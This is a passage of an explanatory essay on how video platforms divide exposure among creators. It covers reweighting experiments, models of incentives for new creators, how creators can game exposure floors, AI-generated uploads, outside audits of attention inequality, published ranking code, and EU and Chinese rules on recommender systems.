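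new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−α × group's satisfaction)

The number α sets how fast the weights change. Poorly served groups gain weight relative to others. The platform can then pay creators more for reaching those groups or show those groups a wider range of creators.

They tested the second option for three weeks on Instagram Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, with a co-diverted test that put 3% of users and 3% of creators in each test group. Instagram normally matched each user only with the 1% of new videos scored most relevant to them. For the test, they sorted users into hundreds of groups by country, gender and activity, and updated each group's weight daily based on changes in likes per impression. Groups with higher weights drew on a wider pool, from the top 5% of new videos to the top 90%.

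Likes per impression rose 1.13%, impressions of new videos 0.76%, and the number of topics each user watched 0.71%. All three were statistically significant. Likes per impression rose 1.36% in the smallest user groups, which together supplied about a quarter of traffic, compared with 0.43% in the five largest.

Yao and colleagues suggest that many creators began making videos for niche audiences. But they do not report what creators made, and a wider choice of existing videos could have produced the same results. The number of creators active each day rose by 0.17% among those with more than 1,000 followers and by 0.06% among smaller creators, whom exposure rules usually aim to help. They published no margins of error for these figures. Among the larger creators, the change went from −0.2% in the first week to 0.48% in the third, so a longer test might have shown a clearer response.

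### When helping newcomers pays

*Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* models a newcomer who decides how much effort to put into a video before anyone sees it. More effort raises μ, the chance that a viewer engages, but each further improvement costs more than the last. The platform guarantees *q* test impressions. If enough of those viewers engage, the newcomer gets a further *H* impressions and a one-time cash bounty *B*. The newcomer's payoff is

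αμ[*q* + *H* × P(μ)] + *B* × P(μ) − cost of effort

where α is the creator's share of the revenue from each engagement and P(μ) is the chance of passing the test.

A test encourages effort most when a small improvement greatly raises the chance of passing. Suppose a newcomer gets ten test impressions and could, with more effort, raise the engagement rate from 20% to 25%. If passing takes three engagements, the chance of passing rises from 32% to 47%. If it takes only one, the chance rises from 89% to 94%. If it takes eight, the chance stays below 0.1% either way, so the extra effort is almost certainly wasted.

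In the model, the platform should also give the guaranteed impressions as early as possible, because creators value early income more than later income, while the test result depends only on the number of impressions. The platform should add impressions until one more would be worth no more than the viewer attention it uses, and set the bounty by the same principle.

Guaranteed exposure increases effort in this model but reduced it in the four-creator game, because the creators are rewarded differently. The newcomer is paid for engagement, so a better video earns more from the same guaranteed impressions. C valued only impressions and got ten of them without improving anything. A platform that guarantees exposure can therefore preserve the incentive to improve by paying creators for engagement instead of impressions.

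Wang, Feng and Wan (2026), in *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platforms*, ask when a platform that wants only revenue should send viewers to newcomers instead of stars. Their creators make no strategic choices. Each has a fixed capability ρ for turning views into advertising revenue and followers, and followers bring in further revenue through subscriptions or tips. The value of one more view is

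ρ × [1 + (*r*/δ) × new followers per view]

where *r* is the fee per follower and δ is the rate at which the platform discounts future income. In the simpler version of the model, new followers per view equal *p*ρ(1 − *S*/*m*), where *p* is a conversion rate, *S* is the creator's current following and *m* is the largest following the creator could have. The best rule sends all views to the creator with the highest value until another creator's value is equal, then divides views so that the values stay equal.

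In one of the paper's examples, *r* is 2, δ and *p* are 1, the star's capability is 2 and the newcomer's is 1.5. A newcomer with no followers is worth 1.5 × (1 + 2 × 1.5) = 6 per view. The star is worth 10 per view with no followers, 6 with half the possible followers, and 2 with all of them. The newcomer should therefore start getting views once the star has half the possible followers. A newcomer with a capability below about 0.78 should never get any, because even a star with all the possible followers is worth more per view.

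If followers pay nothing, *r* is 0 and the star always gets every view. If existing followers attract others by word of mouth, a newcomer becomes more valuable as their following grows. The platform may then do best to send all views to the newcomer for a while, even when the star is currently worth more per view.

In simulations with word of mouth, the best rule earned 10% to 25% more than always choosing the most capable creators. Wang and colleagues also tested a simple rule that adjusts each creator's score for follower count. It worked best when it favoured creators with fewer followers, but favouring them too strongly wasted views. These results give a platform a commercial reason to help promising newcomers, but not to guarantee exposure for every creator.

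### How creators can exploit an exposure floor

Guaranteeing each video a minimum number of impressions rewards creators for mass uploading, and the platform soon runs out of impressions to guarantee. If the minimum is ten, a hundred viewers who see one video each provide enough impressions for only ten videos.

Suppose the platform instead reserves 40 impressions and divides them equally among all uploads. This is the β = 0 case in Yao and colleagues' model of how often creators post. If making a video takes effort worth 2.5 impressions, each of the four creators posts three videos in equilibrium. Each receives ten impressions, the same as if everyone posted one video, but puts in effort worth three quarters of those impressions. If a new tool reduces the effort per video to the equivalent of 0.25 impressions, each creator posts 30 videos and still receives ten impressions.

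Setting a floor for each account removes the reward for extra uploads but rewards extra accounts. In the four-creator feed, D can open a second account and post the same video there. D's guaranteed impressions double to 20, with the extra ten all taken from A. In each of those ten impressions, a cooking viewer watches for 6 seconds instead of 20, so total lost watch time rises by 140 seconds, from 220 to 360. The loss is now 13.8% of the maximum watch time, up from 8.5%.

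Exposure in proportion to average merit has the same weakness. Two accounts with D's average of 6 seconds would together receive about 17% of impressions, compared with 9% for one. Under ranking by engagement alone, a second account gains D nothing, because A outranks both copies of the video.

### Defences and the creators they exclude

A platform can give one floor to each verified person, however many accounts that person has. D's guarantee then stays at ten impressions. But this excludes people who lack identity documents or have good reason to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers. The platform also needs a rule for organisations, since a ten-person studio would get ten floors if each member could claim one, but only one if the studio counted as a single person. Someone could still cheat by paying other people to register.

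A quality threshold denies guaranteed exposure to creators of low-value videos. If the four-creator feed guarantees ten impressions only to creators whose predicted watch time averages at least 10 seconds, D no longer qualifies and the loss in watch time falls from 220 seconds to 80. Creators just below the threshold also have a reason to improve. But a threshold of 15 seconds would exclude C, whose average is 13.2 seconds, even though cooking viewers would watch C for 18 seconds. The platform should measure quality among suitable viewers, and it must give newcomers a trial before applying the threshold. Any threshold based on popularity would still exclude some of the political speakers whom Brown's floor is meant to help.

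A floor can also expire, for example after 200 impressions. Viewers would then lose 2,800 seconds in total to D's guarantee, and creators could not rely on it indefinitely instead of improving. However, expiry also ends the guarantee for creators who develop slowly or whose audience will always be small. It also encourages creators to abandon an account when its guarantee runs out and open another, so an expiring floor works best when the platform can recognise returning creators.

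### AI-generated video

AI tools make mass uploading much easier. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale over Preference*, studied the effects in the Local Life channel of a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. They do not name the platform, but several of them work at Kuaishou. From June 2024 to May 2025, about 35% of the channel's active creators used the platform's own AI tool, and AI-generated videos made up about 30% of uploads.

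Shi and colleagues matched 2,497 creators who had recently adopted the tool with similar creators who had not. Over two months, the adopters typically posted four more videos. The two groups had similar total counts of complete views and of views that passed a minimum length.

Viewers liked the AI-generated videos less. In 47,288 matched pairs of viewings, the share that passed the minimum length was 7.6 percentage points lower for these videos, and the share watched to the end was 2.7 points lower. The adopters therefore made up for weaker results per video by posting more videos. They benefited if the tool saved enough effort per video, even though viewers preferred videos that weren't AI-generated.

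The recommender partly offset the advantage of uploading many videos. Among 178,854 matched pairs of videos, the AI-generated ones typically received 59 fewer impressions in their first 31 days, and they reached 90% of their total for that period two days sooner. When uploads of AI-generated videos increased, each new one tended to get less exposure over the following days, and more of them received ten impressions or fewer. Viewers' average engagement stayed about the same as AI uploads grew.

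This pattern does not prove that the increase in uploads caused the fall in exposure, and creators who adopt AI tools may differ from others in ways that matching misses. The data also end in May 2025, so they do not cover viewers' responses to newer video generators.

An exposure floor for each video would stop the recommender from making this adjustment. A creator who replaced two filmed videos with ten generated ones would get five times as much guaranteed exposure, even if viewers skipped most of them. A floor for each creator would not reward the extra uploads.

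A platform could also exclude AI-generated videos from its guarantees, but it would have to identify them. Shi and colleagues relied on labels that the platform's own tool attaches automatically. If those labels reduced creators' exposure, some creators would switch to outside tools that do not attach them. Unlike a quality threshold, this rule would also exclude people who use AI to make videos that viewers value.

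### YouTube's rule on original Shorts

Copying another creator's video takes even less effort. On 1 October 2026, YouTube announced that recommendations for Shorts, its short videos, would further favour original content and reduce the reach of videos re-uploaded from other creators. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*, channels that mainly collect or re-upload others' videos without significant changes will probably get less distribution. MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (2026) likens the change to recent ones at Meta and X.

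The rule makes copying less profitable and should return some exposure to the original creators. Reused clips can still appear if a creator adds something such as commentary, storytelling or meaningful editing, and creators who cut clips from their own longer videos will probably not be affected (Oberoi, 2026, *YouTube is cleaning up one of the worst parts of Shorts*).

A rule against re-uploading does little to limit mass-produced AI video, because AI videos can be made cheaply without copying anyone's upload. Copiers may respond by adding just enough commentary or editing to pass. Since YouTube judges whole channels, they could also mix copied videos with original ones, or start a new channel after a demotion.

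Creators can adjust to a rule only if they know how it applies to them. In *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, Rijo (2026) reports that YouTube gave no start date, no period after which a demoted channel could recover, and no screen where creators could check their status. A creator whose views fall may therefore not know whether YouTube has classified the channel as a copier or viewers have lost interest.

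## Checking a platform's exposure from outside

When a video's views fall, its creator and outside researchers usually cannot tell whether the platform demoted it or viewers lost interest. Platforms usually show how many views a video has, but not how many people they could have recommended it to or why they recommended other videos instead. With public data, it is fairly easy to show that views are unequal, but much harder to show that the ranking is unfair.

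### Sampling videos at random

Search results and recommendations favour popular videos, so researchers need a random sample to see how views are spread across a platform. Every video has an identifier in its web address, so researchers can build this sample by guessing identifiers at random and keeping the ones that lead to a video.

In *Dialing for Videos* (2023), McGrady, Zheng and colleagues sampled YouTube videos at random, using data from 2022. They tried about 18 trillion possible addresses to find 10,016 videos, according to RedShark News' *YouTube statistics highlight one of the problems with the creator economy*. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) reports that 13% of the videos had more than 1,000 views, 4.9% had none, and the 16 most-viewed videos had more than half of all the views in the sample.

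*TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method for YouTube, which takes a few hours, and a similar one for TikTok, which takes months. The YouTube results are on a public website, where anyone can look up how a video compares with the rest. A video with only 150 views ranks at the 68th percentile.

TikTok's post identifiers include the second of upload, which narrows the search for valid identifiers. In *Political supply on TikTok*, Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues (2025) reduced the possible identifiers for each second from 4.3 billion to 400,000 and tried them all. They collected 3.6 billion US posts from October 2024 to October 2025 and found that a small elite of producers received an extreme share of attention.

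Easier ways of collecting videos can distort the results. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of TikTok's official research tool that found more than 55% of the videos returned by its "random" option were from Saturdays. *WhichTok?* (2026) compared two modes of the official tool with Apify, an outside data-collection service, and found that Apify returned videos with higher view counts for the same hashtags and keywords.

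Even a random sample has limits. Among the sampled YouTube videos, the top 16 averaged more than 3% of the sample's views each, so including one more or one fewer such video would noticeably change the result. View counts also combine views from recommendations with those from searches, links and visits to a creator's page.

A sample of videos does not show how views are divided among creators. Suppose one creator posts 99 videos with ten views each, and another posts a single video with 990. One video in a hundred then has half of all the views, but the two creators have the same number of views.

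### How concentrated attention is

The most complete measurement came from inside a platform. In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) used Twitter's logs for more than 100 million people who posted in August 2021. They counted an impression when at least half of a post was visible for at least half a second. The top 1% of authors received more than 70% of the impressions, likes and every other response measured, and the Gini coefficient for each was above 0.95. The data left out authors whose posts the feed never selected, so inequality among everyone who posted was probably higher.

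Twitter has since become X and replaced its ranking system. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) provide a newer figure in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*. They ran 120 test accounts for six weeks during the 2024 US presidential election and recorded the posts X recommended to them. They report an average Gini coefficient above 0.45 among authors the accounts did not follow.

| Platform and period | Method | Result |
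|---|---|---|
| Twitter, August 2021 | Company logs | Top 1% of authors had over 70% of impressions; Gini above 0.95 |
| YouTube, 2022 | Random sample of 10,016 videos | Top 16 videos had over half of all views |
| X, 2024 | 120 test accounts | Average Gini above 0.45 for authors the accounts did not follow |
| TikTok in the US, October 2024 to October 2025 | Near-complete search of identifiers | Extreme concentration on a small elite of producers |

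The two Gini coefficients cover different sets of authors, so they do not show that exposure on X became more equal. Test accounts can record only the authors who appear in their feeds, while Twitter's logs included many authors with almost no audience. Adding such authors raises the coefficient even if nobody else's exposure changes. In the four-creator feed with a floor of ten, the coefficient rises from 0.45 to 0.73 if the platform also counts four creators with no impressions.

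### Why inequality does not prove unfair ranking

Showing A to everyone in the four-creator feed produces the highest possible Gini coefficient for that feed, even though the platform has only followed viewers' tastes. Real creators also differ in quality, effort and following, and many do not want a large audience. Zheng and colleagues found that people often use YouTube and TikTok to share everyday moments with a few others, so a video with 20 views may have reached everyone it was meant for.

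Edelson, Haugen and McCoy (2025), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explain that a feed built to find widely appealing posts concentrates views, while one that matches people with niche interests spreads them out. They found attention significantly more unequal on X than in the random sample of YouTube, as Zheng and colleagues report. This comparison shows that the platforms differ, but not whether either one treats its creators fairly.

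Comparing the parts of a single feed is more informative. Lazovich and colleagues found that Twitter's recommendations from accounts a reader did not follow were distributed more unequally among authors than those from accounts the reader followed. The difference was large among authors with few followers and almost disappeared among those with very many. They attribute this to many of these recommendations travelling through the social network, so that each new follower also gave an author a chance to reach that follower's followers. The comparison identifies a part of the system that offered little to small accounts, though the researchers could not separate the algorithm's influence from the network's.

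Careless comparisons can also produce false evidence of unfairness. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, tested whether TikTok was "shadow banning" accounts on one side of political disputes (reducing their reach without telling them). In April 2026, they collected hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts and divided each count by the account's number of followers.

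Ibrahim and Girmay found no gap in reach between the two sides of a disputed topic when they gave each account a single value. When they instead treated tens of thousands of hourly video records as independent, they found a gap with a probability below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of arising by chance. This second analysis overstated the evidence because repeated records of the same video are not independent.

The side that had seemed suppressed also had larger accounts. On TikTok, views depend only weakly on follower count, so dividing views by followers makes large accounts look underexposed. If two videos each get 50,000 views, an account with a million followers has 50 views per thousand followers, while an account with 10,000 followers has 5,000.

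The study rules out moderate or large differences in reach between these accounts, but not small ones or the demotion of particular posts. Ibrahim and Girmay note that view counts reflect both the platform's choices and the audience's, and that only internal logs could separate the two.

### Experiments with test accounts and test videos

Test accounts let researchers control what the platform knows about a viewer. Ye and colleagues gave their accounts different political leanings and found the most unequal exposure in the feeds of right-leaning accounts. However, their 120 accounts cannot represent a platform's users, and a creator who appears in none of the test feeds may have a large audience elsewhere.

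Researchers can also compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (Price, 2026) reports on an experiment in which X's algorithm increased engagement, showed more posts from activists and made news organisations less visible. This is good evidence that the ranking changed who got exposure, but not that the change was unfair, because a chronological feed is itself biased towards people who post often.

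Chen et al. (2026), in *Identifying Political Manipulation Behind TikTok's Algorithm*, registered a plan to upload TikTok videos containing politically sensitive text that software can read but people cannot see. They will compare the videos' views over the first 12 hours. Since viewers cannot react to the hidden text, a difference in views would suggest that the platform caused it. The experiment runs until the end of December 2026. The same method could test whether a platform penalises a topic or a language, but it would not show how the platform treats established creators with real followers.

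### Statistics from creators

Creators can see more about their own posts than outsiders can. Instagram, for example, shows them how many of their viewers were followers. If enough creators donated these figures, researchers could check whether a platform was recommending small accounts to new people. But the creators who volunteer may be unusually ambitious, successful or aggrieved. Guinaudeau and colleagues describe donated data as small convenience samples.

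Companies that sell analytics tools have larger datasets. One of them, Metricool, studied 2.31 million posts from more than 92,000 accounts, as reported in Net Influencer's *TikTok content volume up nearly 80 percent in early 2026* (2026). TikTok posts averaged about 32,900 views in January and February 2026, 31% fewer than a year earlier.

Views per post fell, but the number of posts grew by nearly 80%, so the accounts' total views must have risen by about 24%. Views per post can fall simply because creators post more, so the drop doesn't show that TikTok cut everyone's reach. The accounts also belong to people who use a professional analytics tool, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary creators.

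### Published ranking code

Ranking code can reveal rules that no sample of views would show. When Twitter published code in 2023, an accompanying document gave a reply 27 times the weight of a repost, or 75 times the weight if the post's author answered it. However, CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* noted that key parameters, model weights and data were missing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* added that platforms often change their engagement weights, so a published list is useful only while the company keeps it up to date.

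When X released its new code in January 2026, it promised to publish updates every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land. It published another version on 15 May. X's notes say that the company has removed all its hand-written ranking features and most of its rules of thumb, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm*. Glitchwire's *X open-sources its algorithm again* (2026) says that the new ranking model uses a design taken from the language model Grok-1.

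Replacing hand-written ranking rules with a trained model makes the code shorter but less informative about exposure. A reader of the older code could look for a rule that favoured large accounts, but a trained model can learn the same preference from data without any line of code that states it.

Some rules remain readable. The May code lowers the scores of an author's later posts in the same feed by multiplying them by

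(1 − floor) × decay^*k* + floor

where *k* is the number of that author's posts already placed. If the floor is 0.2 and the decay is 0.5, an author's second post keeps 60% of its score. If the decay is 0.9, it keeps 92%. The formula shows that X limits repetition, but the strength of the limit depends on the settings in use.

Even complete code would not show how exposure is divided, because that also depends on who posts, who is watching and what the model predicts. An outsider would also need proof that the platform runs the code it published and does not override it by hand. Edelson and colleagues cite leaked TikTok documents about "heating", in which staff boosted chosen videos until they reached a set number of views. A random sample of videos would not reveal which popular ones had been heated.

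### What platforms promise

Instagram has made one of the clearest public commitments to small creators. In *Helping Creators Find New Audiences* (2024), the company acknowledged that its ranking had given more reach to creators with large followings and to accounts that collect other people's posts. It promised "a more equal chance of breaking through" and said it would add a ranking signal that gives smaller creators more distribution, replace reposts with the originals in recommendations, label reposts, and stop recommending accounts that mainly repost.

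The admission matters because outsiders could not easily have proved that the ranking contributed to the inequality. The promised result is harder to verify. In 2025, Social Media Today reported Instagram's claim that creators now had significantly more opportunities to reach a wider audience, partly because the app first shows each new reel to a small group of non-followers who may like it. Small creators can be recommended more often without gaining a larger share of all recommendations. If recommendations of small creators grow by 10% while all recommendations grow by 20%, small creators' share falls by about 8%.

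To support its claim, Instagram could publish the share of recommended impressions that went to accounts in each follower range before and after the change, keeping each account in its original range.

Kuaishou has said that it uses a Gini coefficient to limit the gap between its most and least watched creators. This is a more specific commitment, but its meaning depends on which creators the company counts, what period it covers, and whether it measures impressions or views. Some creators can also have no audience under such a limit, as in the four-creator feed with language parity, where the coefficient is 0.50 but B and D have no audience. Kuaishou's trials of DualRec had a comparison group, so they are stronger evidence that the platform helps new videos, but they did not test a limit on the Gini coefficient.

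### What the law requires

The main European and Chinese rules on recommendation mostly require platforms to explain their ranking, give users choices and avoid certain abuses. They do not set an exposure quota for creators.

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 covers platforms through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers, so it helps a shop on a marketplace more than a video creator who earns only advertising revenue. Article 5 requires these platforms to state in their terms "the main parameters determining ranking" and why those parameters matter more than others. If businesses can pay to rank higher, the platform must explain how. Article 7 requires platforms to disclose any preferential treatment of their own products or of particular sellers, but does not ban it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a plan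 to simplify digital law.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers social and video feeds directly:

- Article 27 requires platforms to explain "the main parameters used in their recommender systems" in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.
- Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user.
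- Article 17 requires a platform to give reasons when it demotes a post because it considers the post illegal or against its terms. A creator who merely loses out in ordinary ranking gets no such explanation.
- Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from their recommenders. These include risks to free expression, media pluralism and non-discrimination.
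- Article 40 gives researchers access to public data and, with approval, to internal data for studying systemic risks in the EU.

Access to internal data could solve the problem that Ibrahim and Girmay describe, because researchers can use impression logs to separate what a platform offered from what viewers chose. But they would have to connect an exposure study to one of the systemic risks. Zheng and colleagues describe the implementation of the access rules as uneven.

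Courts and regulators have enforced some of these duties. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled that X had not properly explained why it restricted the visibility of a user's account. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and to keep that choice in place. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In January 2026, the Commission extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of the platform's new Grok-based recommender. None of these cases concerned whether a platform had divided exposure fairly among creators.

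China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in effect since March 2022, require platforms to publish the basic principles, purposes and main workings of their recommenders and to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Article 12 encourages platforms to remove duplicates and vary what they show, which could help lesser-known creators but doesn't guarantee them exposure. Article 14 bans using algorithms to suppress information, recommend it excessively or manipulate rankings in order to influence public opinion or evade supervision.

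Article 11 comes closest to a duty about who gets exposure. It requires platforms to actively present content that fits "mainstream values" in prominent places such as home screens and trending lists. This favours approved content but does not equalise creators' audiences. Enforcement has had similar priorities. A national campaign from November 2024 to February 2025 targeted practices including the manipulation of trending lists and the use of feeds that narrow what users see. In September 2025, the internet regulator disciplined Xiaohongshu, Weibo and Kuaishou over celebrity gossip and other unwelcome material in their trending lists.
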